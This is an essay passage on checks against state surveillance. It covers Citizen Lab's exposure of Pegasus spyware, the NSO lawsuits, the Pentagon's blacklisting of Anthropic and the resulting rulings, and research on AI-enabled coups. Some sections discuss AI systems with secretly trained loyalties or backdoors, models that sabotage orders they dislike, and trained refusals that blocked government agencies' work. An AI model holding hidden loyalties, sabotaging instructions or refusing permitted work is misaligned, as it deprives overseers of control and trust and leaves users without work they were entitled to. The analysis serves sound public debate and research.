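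Internet access may help either the government or protesters, depending on the timing. In *The Internet and Political Protest in Autocracies* (2019), Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød compared cities in more than 60 autocracies. Protests were less likely to start where more people were online, but internet access helped protests continue and spread once they had started. One explanation is that a government can censor and monitor effectively in quiet times but struggles to keep up once a crowd is in the street. This matches events in Minsk, where the government cut the internet on election day in 2020 and protesters used circumvention tools to get onto Telegram and organise.

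Correlations like these can refute simple claims, such as that putting people online will bring down dictators, but they are much weaker evidence of causes. A dictatorship with plenty of money and a loyal police force can afford more surveillance, and would probably last longer even without it. Governments may also buy surveillance because they expect unrest. The study of Chinese facial recognition used the weather to get around this problem. Success rates can also fall because the weakest dictatorships have already gone, leaving today's movements with stronger opponents.

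None of these studies measures what hackers add to a resistance movement. Few movements have had a group like the Cyber Partisans, and those that have may otherwise differ from the rest, such as by having many skilled programmers in exile. For now, the best evidence about intrusion comes from following particular breaches. In Belarus, the clearest results came from records that journalists could check.

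## Researchers who expose government spyware

Researchers can expose a state's hacking by examining the phones it has hacked. The best-known group doing this is Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto. It has found commercial spyware on the phones of journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians in dictatorships and democracies. The companies that sell spyware say it is for investigating terrorism and serious crime. Hacking people because of their journalism, legal work or opposition politics fits the definition of misuse.

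### How spyware gets round encryption

End-to-end encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but the message has to be readable on the phones themselves. Spyware takes over one of the phones and copies the message before encryption or after decryption.

To install spyware secretly and remotely, a government usually needs a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker does not know about and so has not fixed. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to break into a device.

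NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sells its spyware, Pegasus, only to governments. Papers that appear to be its product documentation from 2013 describe two ways to infect a phone. In a one-click attack, the target has to open a link in a text message. In a zero-click attack, a special kind of text message makes the phone open the link by itself. The link leads to a server that identifies the type of phone and sends an exploit that works on it. If the attack fails, the browser shows an ordinary website so that the target suspects nothing.

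### The text messages to Ahmed Mansoor

On 10 and 11 August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received two text messages that promised "new secrets" about torture in the country's prisons. Each contained a link. Attackers had already targeted Mansoor with spyware from two other companies, in 2011 and 2012, so he sent the messages to Citizen Lab instead of opening the links.

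Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) explains why the researchers recognised the address. While tracking an earlier campaign against critics of the Emirati government, they had found a web page that secretly loaded another site in a frame one pixel wide. They noted how that site's server responded to requests, searched the internet for servers that responded the same way, and found 237. One of those servers used the address in Mansoor's messages.

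Spyware operators often disable a link after one click or a short time, but this one still worked. The researchers typed it into the browser of an iPhone they had reset to its factory settings. The page stayed blank for about ten seconds, then the browser closed. Meanwhile, they captured the code that the server sent to the phone. Together with the security company Lookout, they found that it used three unknown flaws in turn:

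1. A flaw in the browser let a web page run the attacker's code inside the browser.
2. A flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, revealed where the kernel was in the phone's memory. The phone changes this location each time it starts, to make attacks harder.
3. Another flaw in the kernel let the attacker turn off the check that stops an iPhone from running unapproved software.

The code then installed the spyware, which could record WhatsApp calls, copy messages and passwords, track the phone's location and switch on its microphone. It also disabled Apple's automatic updates.

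The spyware's files contained hundreds of labels with the word "Pegasus". Old internet scans also pointed to NSO, because 19 of the 237 servers had once given the same unusual response as two servers whose web addresses NSO had registered. The evidence that the Emirati government sent the messages is circumstantial. The government had targeted Mansoor before, and only governments can buy Pegasus.

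Apple released a fix about ten days after the researchers' first report. In *Disarming a Cyber Mercenary, Patching Apple Zero Days*, Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, suggested that the hundreds of millions of people receiving it should pause to thank Mansoor. But police arrested Mansoor in March 2017, and the next year a court sentenced him to ten years in prison over his social media posts.

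This investigation depended on the target being suspicious and the link still working. A zero-click attack may leave no message to forward, so researchers have to look for traces on an already infected phone. In 2021 Citizen Lab found such an attack in a backup of a Saudi activist's iPhone, and Apple fixed the flaw it exploited within a week. Later that year, Apple began warning users when it believed a state had targeted them.

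### The market for software flaws

Finding a zero-day takes the same skills whether the finder reports it or sells it. In November 2015 Zerodium, a company that buys exploits, paid $1 million for a set similar to the one sent to Mansoor. In August 2016 Apple announced its first rewards for reporting flaws, up to $200,000. By 2024 another buyer, Crowdfense, was offering between $5 million and $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in 2025, before bonuses.

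Some people work on both spyware and protection against it. Two of NSO's three founders also founded Kaymera, which sells protection for phones. Kaymera's website reprinted an article saying that they "play both sides of the cyber wars".

Researchers who refuse to supply this market have little effect on it, because a single seller can supply an exploit that works on millions of phones. Reporting a flaw does more, because the fix makes the exploit useless against updated phones, even for those who have already bought it. AI systems that find software flaws could help both the people who report them and the people who sell exploits.

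A government can use the same exploit against many targets. If an exploit costs $1 million and infects 1,400 phones, the cost is about $700 per phone. If researchers discover it after ten infections, the cost is $100,000 per phone. Exposure can therefore make spyware much more expensive per phone, even if it never leads to a trial.

### The Hacking Team leak

In July 2015 a hacker using the name Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of files from Hacking Team, the Italian company whose spyware had infected Mansoor's laptop in 2012. Citizen Lab had already concluded from internet scans that Sudan was probably a customer. The leaked files included a €480,000 invoice to Sudan's intelligence service, which is more direct evidence than researchers outside a company can usually get.

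The Hacking Team leak also helped researchers investigate other companies. It included NSO documentation that a firm reselling surveillance technology to the Mexican government had forwarded to Hacking Team. Citizen Lab used this documentation a year later to explain the attack on Mansoor.

The intruder also put bystanders at risk. The files contained working exploits for Adobe Flash, a program on most computers at the time, and criminals began using them within days.

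Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, but a new owner turned the company into Memento Labs in 2019, and in 2025 the security company Kaspersky found new spyware from Memento Labs. Phineas Fisher was therefore too optimistic in claiming that a hundred hours of one person's work could undo years of work by a rich company.

### American sanctions and the WhatsApp lawsuit

In May 2019 NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to attack about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp discovered the attack, and Citizen Lab helped it identify the targets. The targets included more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists, according to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). WhatsApp sued NSO that October.

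The American government put NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on a trade blacklist in November 2021, four months after a group of newsrooms and Amnesty International published a large investigation of Pegasus. American firms now need a licence to sell the two companies technology. In 2022 NSO laid off about 100 of its 700 employees. In March 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant risk to American security or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments.

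Researchers had supplied much of the public evidence, but the government was also protecting its own staff. When it announced the order, it said it knew or suspected that spyware had targeted at least 50 American officials abroad.

WhatsApp's case took longer. Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO had broken US federal and California computer-crime laws. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages. WhatsApp's law firm, Davis Polk, calls this the first jury verdict against a commercial spyware company in an American court.

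On 17 October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025). This was nine times the compensation, the most she thought the law allowed. Courthouse News quotes her as saying she lacked a sufficient basis to find NSO's behaviour "particularly egregious". The total damages were less than Crowdfense had offered for a single method of hacking an iPhone.

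The injunction she issued on the same day threatened NSO more. It bars the company from selling any technology that interacts with WhatsApp and from opening accounts there, and orders it to destroy code that depends on the app. According to SecurityWeek, NSO had argued that such an order could "force it out of business". But the injunction does not stop NSO from attacking phones through other companies' software.

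The injunction has also been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of sending its users malicious links and asked the court to hold the company in contempt. Hamilton refused on 16 October. *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the evidence came from one Meta investigator, who attributed 23 new accounts to NSO without disclosing how. Hamilton found only that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation, and did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

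WhatsApp feared that revealing its methods would help spyware companies avoid detection. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reports that Apple dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, said that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". But a court cannot easily punish a company on evidence that neither the judge nor the company can check.

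Targets of government spying have had less success than WhatsApp in American courts. On 30 September 2026 a federal court dismissed a suit against NSO by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the journalists, says in *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* that they intend to appeal.

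### The American immigration agency and Paragon

The American government has also been a customer. In September 2024 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon, an Israeli company whose spyware, Graphite, can read encrypted messages on a phone. The Biden administration paused the contract to review it. Soon afterwards, an American private equity firm bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice.

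Paragon had presented itself as a more responsible supplier than NSO. In January 2025 WhatsApp said that Paragon's spyware had targeted about 90 of its users, including journalists. Citizen Lab later confirmed that it had infected the phones of two journalists in Europe. The Trump administration nevertheless revived ICE's contract with the company that August.

What ICE did with Graphite is unclear. Michigan Public (2026) found a procurement notice that closed out the contract on 20 January 2026. But on 1 April the agency's acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote to members of Congress that he had approved "cutting-edge technological tools" against fentanyl traffickers who used encrypted messaging. CyberScoop reported this as confirmation that ICE was using Paragon's spyware. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Lyons did not name a company in the letter, and the Department of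 Homeland Security said in May that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its buyer. Lyons may have meant another company's product, or an approval that was no longer in effect.

When 404 Media sued for a copy of the contract, ICE released one but blacked out almost everything important. In a July letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), Senator Gary Peters was still asking why the agency had bought Graphite without competition.

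ICE spends far more on tools for searching phones it has already seized. *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) reports that the agency has set aside $96 million over five years for systems from the Israeli company Cellebrite. That is 48 times the value of the Paragon contract. Fixing the flaws that remote spyware exploits does not necessarily stop these systems, because they work on phones the agency physically holds.

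### The case for police spyware, and what happened in Poland

Police and vendors argue that criminals use encrypted apps too, and that an ordinary wiretap often cannot reveal their messages. Lyons gave this reason and promised that ICE would comply with the constitution. Spyware can also be less intrusive than the alternatives, since a government that hacks one suspect's phone does not need a backdoor into everyone's. Citizen Lab accepts that some uses may be legitimate. In 2016 it withheld its full list of web addresses linked to NSO because police might have been using some of them in lawful operations.

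This defence depends on who chooses the targets and who checks those choices. Polish prosecutors allege that the previous government used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The targets included the lawyer of Donald Tusk, who opposed that government and is now prime minister. Citizen Lab found signs that Pegasus had run on the lawyer's phone at least 18 times in late 2019.

Poland was a democracy with courts, and the 578 people targeted were a tiny share of its population. Having to choose targets protects most people but not opposition leaders, because a government that wants to misuse spyware is likely to target them first.

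NSO says it cannot see what its customers collect. Polish prosecutors disputed this in October 2026, saying that NSO alone controlled the part of the system that infected phones and that the Polish agency lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts (Smalley, 2026, *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*).

In December Tusk said that NSO had "full access" to the data, but the prosecutors had been more careful. Smalley (2026) notes in *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware* that they found the data had passed through foreign servers that NSO controlled, but had no evidence that the company obtained material from particular operations. Even so, a state that buys spyware may be giving a foreign company the means to watch its investigations.

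Citizen Lab exposed the first Polish spyware cases in 2021, while the government responsible was still in office. The parliamentary inquiry gained government support only after voters replaced that government in 2023. It has led to 11 criminal referrals, including several against former senior officials.

### Whether the trade has shrunk

There is no good count of the spyware industry over time. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) lists 435 entities in 42 countries, but only 49 were spyware vendors. The others included investors, suppliers and individuals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial hacking software over the previous decade. Neither figure can show a decline, because both include companies or customers that may since have left the market.

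The companies that the United States blacklisted in 2021 have survived. American investors took control of NSO in 2025. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports with high confidence that someone used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists* (Starks, 2026) reports that this was the first Pegasus infection Citizen Lab had confirmed that year. This could mean that Pegasus is now rarer or harder to detect. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group, called the attacks the country's biggest wave of spyware yet.

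Candiru's spyware has also reappeared. In October 2026 Citizen Lab traced infections at the broadcaster Al Jazeera to targeted advertisements that required no click, according to eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026). The advertising industry's profiles of people, which governments can buy, can therefore also help a spyware operator reach a chosen target.

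Independent researchers contributed most by finding attacks that the companies had missed. Apple had not discovered the three flaws used against Mansoor, and might otherwise have left them open for much longer. But only Apple could fix every iPhone, and WhatsApp had the records and the money to fight NSO in court for years. Both companies also had a commercial reason to act, because they market their products as private.

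The price of iPhone exploits rose from $1 million in 2015 to at least $5 million in 2024, which suggests that these efforts have made spying more expensive. Part of the rise may reflect more governments wanting to buy. If repairs are the main cause, researchers and companies have constrained governments with small budgets, but wealthy states can still afford to hack the few people they most want to watch.

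## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Unlike Citizen Lab's researchers, who work outside the companies that sell surveillance technology, people inside a supplier can refuse to provide it. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon blacklisted the company and turned to its rivals. Two courts have since reached opposite results on whether the blacklisting was legal.

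Few companies could replace Anthropic, so its refusal should have influenced the Pentagon. But AI may eventually replace the analysts, officials and soldiers who could refuse a government's orders.

### Refusal by employees

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video. Many of its staff learned of this early in 2018, and more than 3,000 signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

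The letter was effective largely because AI researchers in 2018 were hard to replace and could easily find other jobs. Google's staff changed what work the company would do, but they had little lasting effect on the military's capabilities, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. The data-analysis company Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024.

The change at Google did not last either. In April 2024 the company fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

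Microsoft's staff had also protested for more than a year against its Israeli contracts. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft fired several protesters that month. In September it cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked the Guardian for its reporting. By then, according to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings and was planning to store them with Amazon.

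### What the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With both exclusions in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

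That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept the two exclusions.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, federal agencies already buy Americans' location records without a warrant. A team of analysts could study the movements of a few hundred people, while an AI system could search everyone's records for people who had visited a particular mosque or clinic. Each purchase might be legal, but many people would regard the result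 as a violation of basic rights.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in either use and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal anyway. If so, the exclusions would have restricted it little in practice, but it objected to a supplier having any say in how it used the technology.

An incident in January made the Pentagon more suspicious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about its use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that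 the episode raised doubts about whether Claude would keep working.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the terms. Otherwise he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or take Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

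### The blacklisting and the rival companies

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

Within hours of the first announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply the Pentagon. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that its agreement reflected the company's prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

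Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had tried to prevent this. In an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, they asked their companies to hold to the same two limits and warned that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the others would give in. A joint refusal might have left the Pentagon without a leading American model, but Anthropic refused alone and the Pentagon took its business to a competitor.

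Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies then backed Anthropic in the case before Lin, arguing that the blacklisting would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, records a similar brief to the appeals court from OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity. They supported Anthropic even though their employers compete with it and count the Pentagon as a customer.

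### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the 2018 law must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. The two laws also define a supply chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of harm, or "otherwise manipulate" an information-technology product |
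| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Much of her evidence came from the officials. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the government had called Anthropic a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

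Officials also did not behave as though they feared sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential. The day after the formal designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The government replied that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought it had done both, negotiating in private while making a public example of the company.

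She also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a copy of Claude running on the Pentagon's systems, though Michael had warned that the company might disable it during an operation. Each new version is a new model, which the Pentagon tests before use. The two exclusions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic could have corrected the misunderstanding if the government had given it a chance to respond first, as the constitution required.

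The government admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. But Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI from any supplier it chose.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these refusals had stopped government users' work more than once. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Katsas accepted that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version for ever, and Anthropic would decide how to train the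 next one.

On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority also allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in the law next to words such as "sabotage". Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its restrictions openly. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, the next supplier would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

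The courts' rulings conflict partly because the statutes differ, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older one. The courts disagree more directly about why the government acted. Lin's explanation fits the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, because a fear of sabotage in military systems cannot explain either. The majority's explanation is more plausible for a narrow exclusion from military systems, since Anthropic would probably have lost that work even if it had refused in silence. Still, losing a contract is much less serious than carrying a label that Congress created for threats to national security. In a related criticism, Lawfare writer Kevin Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements suggest the law had a different target.

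On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted from three earlier cases that it would probably grant a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The government said it would appeal against Lin's ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Until one of these courts acts, the 2018 designation remains in force, but the older one does not.

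### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case is partly about democracy. Voters choose the president and Congress makes the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If a company could forbid lawful operations, it would share in military decisions without answering to the public for them. There is also a practical danger. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that a supplier which reserves control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty.

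Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions. It claims only the right to say what its product is fit for and to decline to sell it for other purposes. Suppliers of any other equipment may warn that it is unsafe in some conditions, and Anthropic knows more than its customers about how Claude fails. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Claude may well be good enough to analyse Americans' data, so the objection to surveillance is mostly moral and political.

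EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) supports Anthropic's right to refuse but argues that people should not have to rely on private negotiations between the military and an AI company to protect them from state surveillance. It blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws. This position answers much of the Pentagon's democratic objection, because a law against mass surveillance would come from elected representatives and would bind every supplier, whereas a contract with Anthropic has no effect once the Pentagon has moved to OpenAI.

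### Whether this was a community's check

Anthropic's refusal was a decision by the leaders of one firm, who could instead have accepted the Pentagon's terms. Employees of rival companies did act as a technical community, coordinating across firms without a central authority, but they did not persuade OpenAI to hold out for the terms Anthropic had wanted.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it controls its product centrally. It keeps Claude's weights to itself, so the Pentagon had to negotiate for access. Philip Zimmermann, by contrast, could not have stopped the Pentagon from using PGP once he had published it. Central control gives a few executives a power over the state that no open-source programmer has, but it also gives the state a single company to threaten.

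Anthropic told Lin that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring, but Lin gave the reports little weight because she had already suspended the measures. Refusing the Pentagon's terms may, however, help a company recruit staff and attract customers who distrust the Pentagon.

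There is no sign yet that the refusal has constrained surveillance. The Pentagon wanted AI without a supplier's veto and found other companies willing to provide it. If Lin's ruling survives, it may make future refusals safer by preventing the government from punishing companies that explain them in public. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusals riskier. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves all contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk.

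### Whether AI replaces the people rulers depend on

Anthropic could refuse because the Pentagon wanted something that it had. Several researchers argue that AI will eventually deprive most other people of that power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, start from the theory that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Seizing or abusing power takes the work of many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers.
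2. Some of them may refuse to take part, or tell the public.
3. AI will become able to do most of their work.
4. An AI system does what its controllers trained it to do, so it need not share those people's scruples.
5. A small group that controls enough AI could therefore seize power without much help.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to one person. A developer could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that becomes apparent only at a decisive moment. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup before anyone else could respond.

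History supports the first two steps. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Surveillance also used to require a great many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers, or roughly one for every 65 inhabitants, and any of them could have warned a neighbour.

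The third step is a forecast, and it is more convincing for surveillance than for physical force. Models can already read messages, compare records and write reports, while machines that could replace riot police or prison guards are much less advanced. If surveillance is automated first, refusal will lose its effect there first. Evidence from China supports this, since police departments there hired fewer people after buying facial recognition. But they still hired some, and hiring fewer officers is far from replacing them all.

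A ruler who uses AI also comes to depend on the people who keep its chips, electricity and data centres running, and they could refuse. But there are far fewer of them than there are soldiers or officials, so a ruler could pay them well and watch them closely. The older check, that soldiers and officials might refuse orders, often fails even without AI. In Belarus, the police and army stayed loyal in 2020, when AI could have replaced hardly any of them.

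Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. Governments pay attention to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and provided much of its security, elections might continue while the government had less and less reason to care about the results. Each step, such as automating one more office to save money, could look sensible.

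Oil states are a partial test, because they can fund themselves without taxing most of their people. Many are dictatorships, but *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state does not depend on its citizens' taxes. But oil states still need people to staff their ministries and police. AI could replace some of those people, so it could weaken citizens' position more than oil has.

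Courts may also move too slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while courts and parliaments continue at their usual pace. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case, on what it treated as an expedited schedule. If technology advanced ten times as fast, it would change as much in those 200 days as it now does in about five and a half years, and a court could easily end up ruling on a system that was no longer in use.

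### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If AI takes over the work of people who might have refused, its designers could train it to refuse too. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that AI systems not help anyone seize power illegally. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to, much as human officials should. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

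A refusal by a widely used model could be very effective. If a government relied on a million copies of one model, all of them might decline an order together, which no army has ever done. But this uniformity could also make an illegal plan less likely to be exposed. Suppose 1,000 people knew of such a plan and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one would do so is above 99.99 per cent. A thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so the chance of exposure might stay near 1 per cent.

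The model would also have to recognise an unlawful order. Two courts spent months and thousands of pages on Anthropic's blacklisting and still disagreed, while a model may have only seconds and the facts its user provides. A dishonest user could split a plan into harmless-looking requests, asking one copy of the model to list the people who visited an address and another to find out where they work. Designers could limit refusals to flagrant cases, such as cancelling an election, but that would allow much of the surveillance that worried Amodei.

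Mistaken refusals cause problems too, as the disease-control agency found. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the D.C. Circuit's argument in May. A model that sabotaged orders it disliked would be dangerous, particularly if its judgement were poor. The proposal requires only that a model decline openly, which leaves a human free to do the task or find another way.

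Whoever trains a model decides what it refuses, and can train it to respect the law or to be secretly loyal to a company or a president. Michael feared that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", which is close to one of the dangers described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, although he had no evidence that Anthropic had put any there. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that outside experts audit models for secret loyalties and that governments buy from several developers. A military that used several models could compare their answers, and a conspirator would have to corrupt all of them.

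The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds a legal obstacle, because the court counted Claude's trained refusals as part of the risk. But a model that refused only unlawful orders would be compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use". Congress could require such models throughout the government, just as soldiers are already legally expected to disobey plainly illegal orders. Congress would have to act before an administration wanted to break the law, since that administration would otherwise buy or train a model that obeyed.

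## The NSA and AI research on code-breaking

In autumn 2026 the NSA reportedly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which had blacklisted Anthropic a few months earlier for refusing its terms, but Anthropic seems to have complied with this request. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had already found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and neither company has publicly said what those weaknesses are.

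This is not clearly misuse. Governments have good reason to keep new code-breaking methods from criminals and foreign spies until people can protect themselves. But the NSA also reads other people's messages, so if it learns of a weakness first, it can exploit the weakness as well as warn people about it. Many cryptographers distrust the agency, not least because of its suspected backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

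### What the companies and the government have said

On 2 December the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The offices said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately told the owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that experts expect to resist quantum computers. The same day, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed a faster move in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

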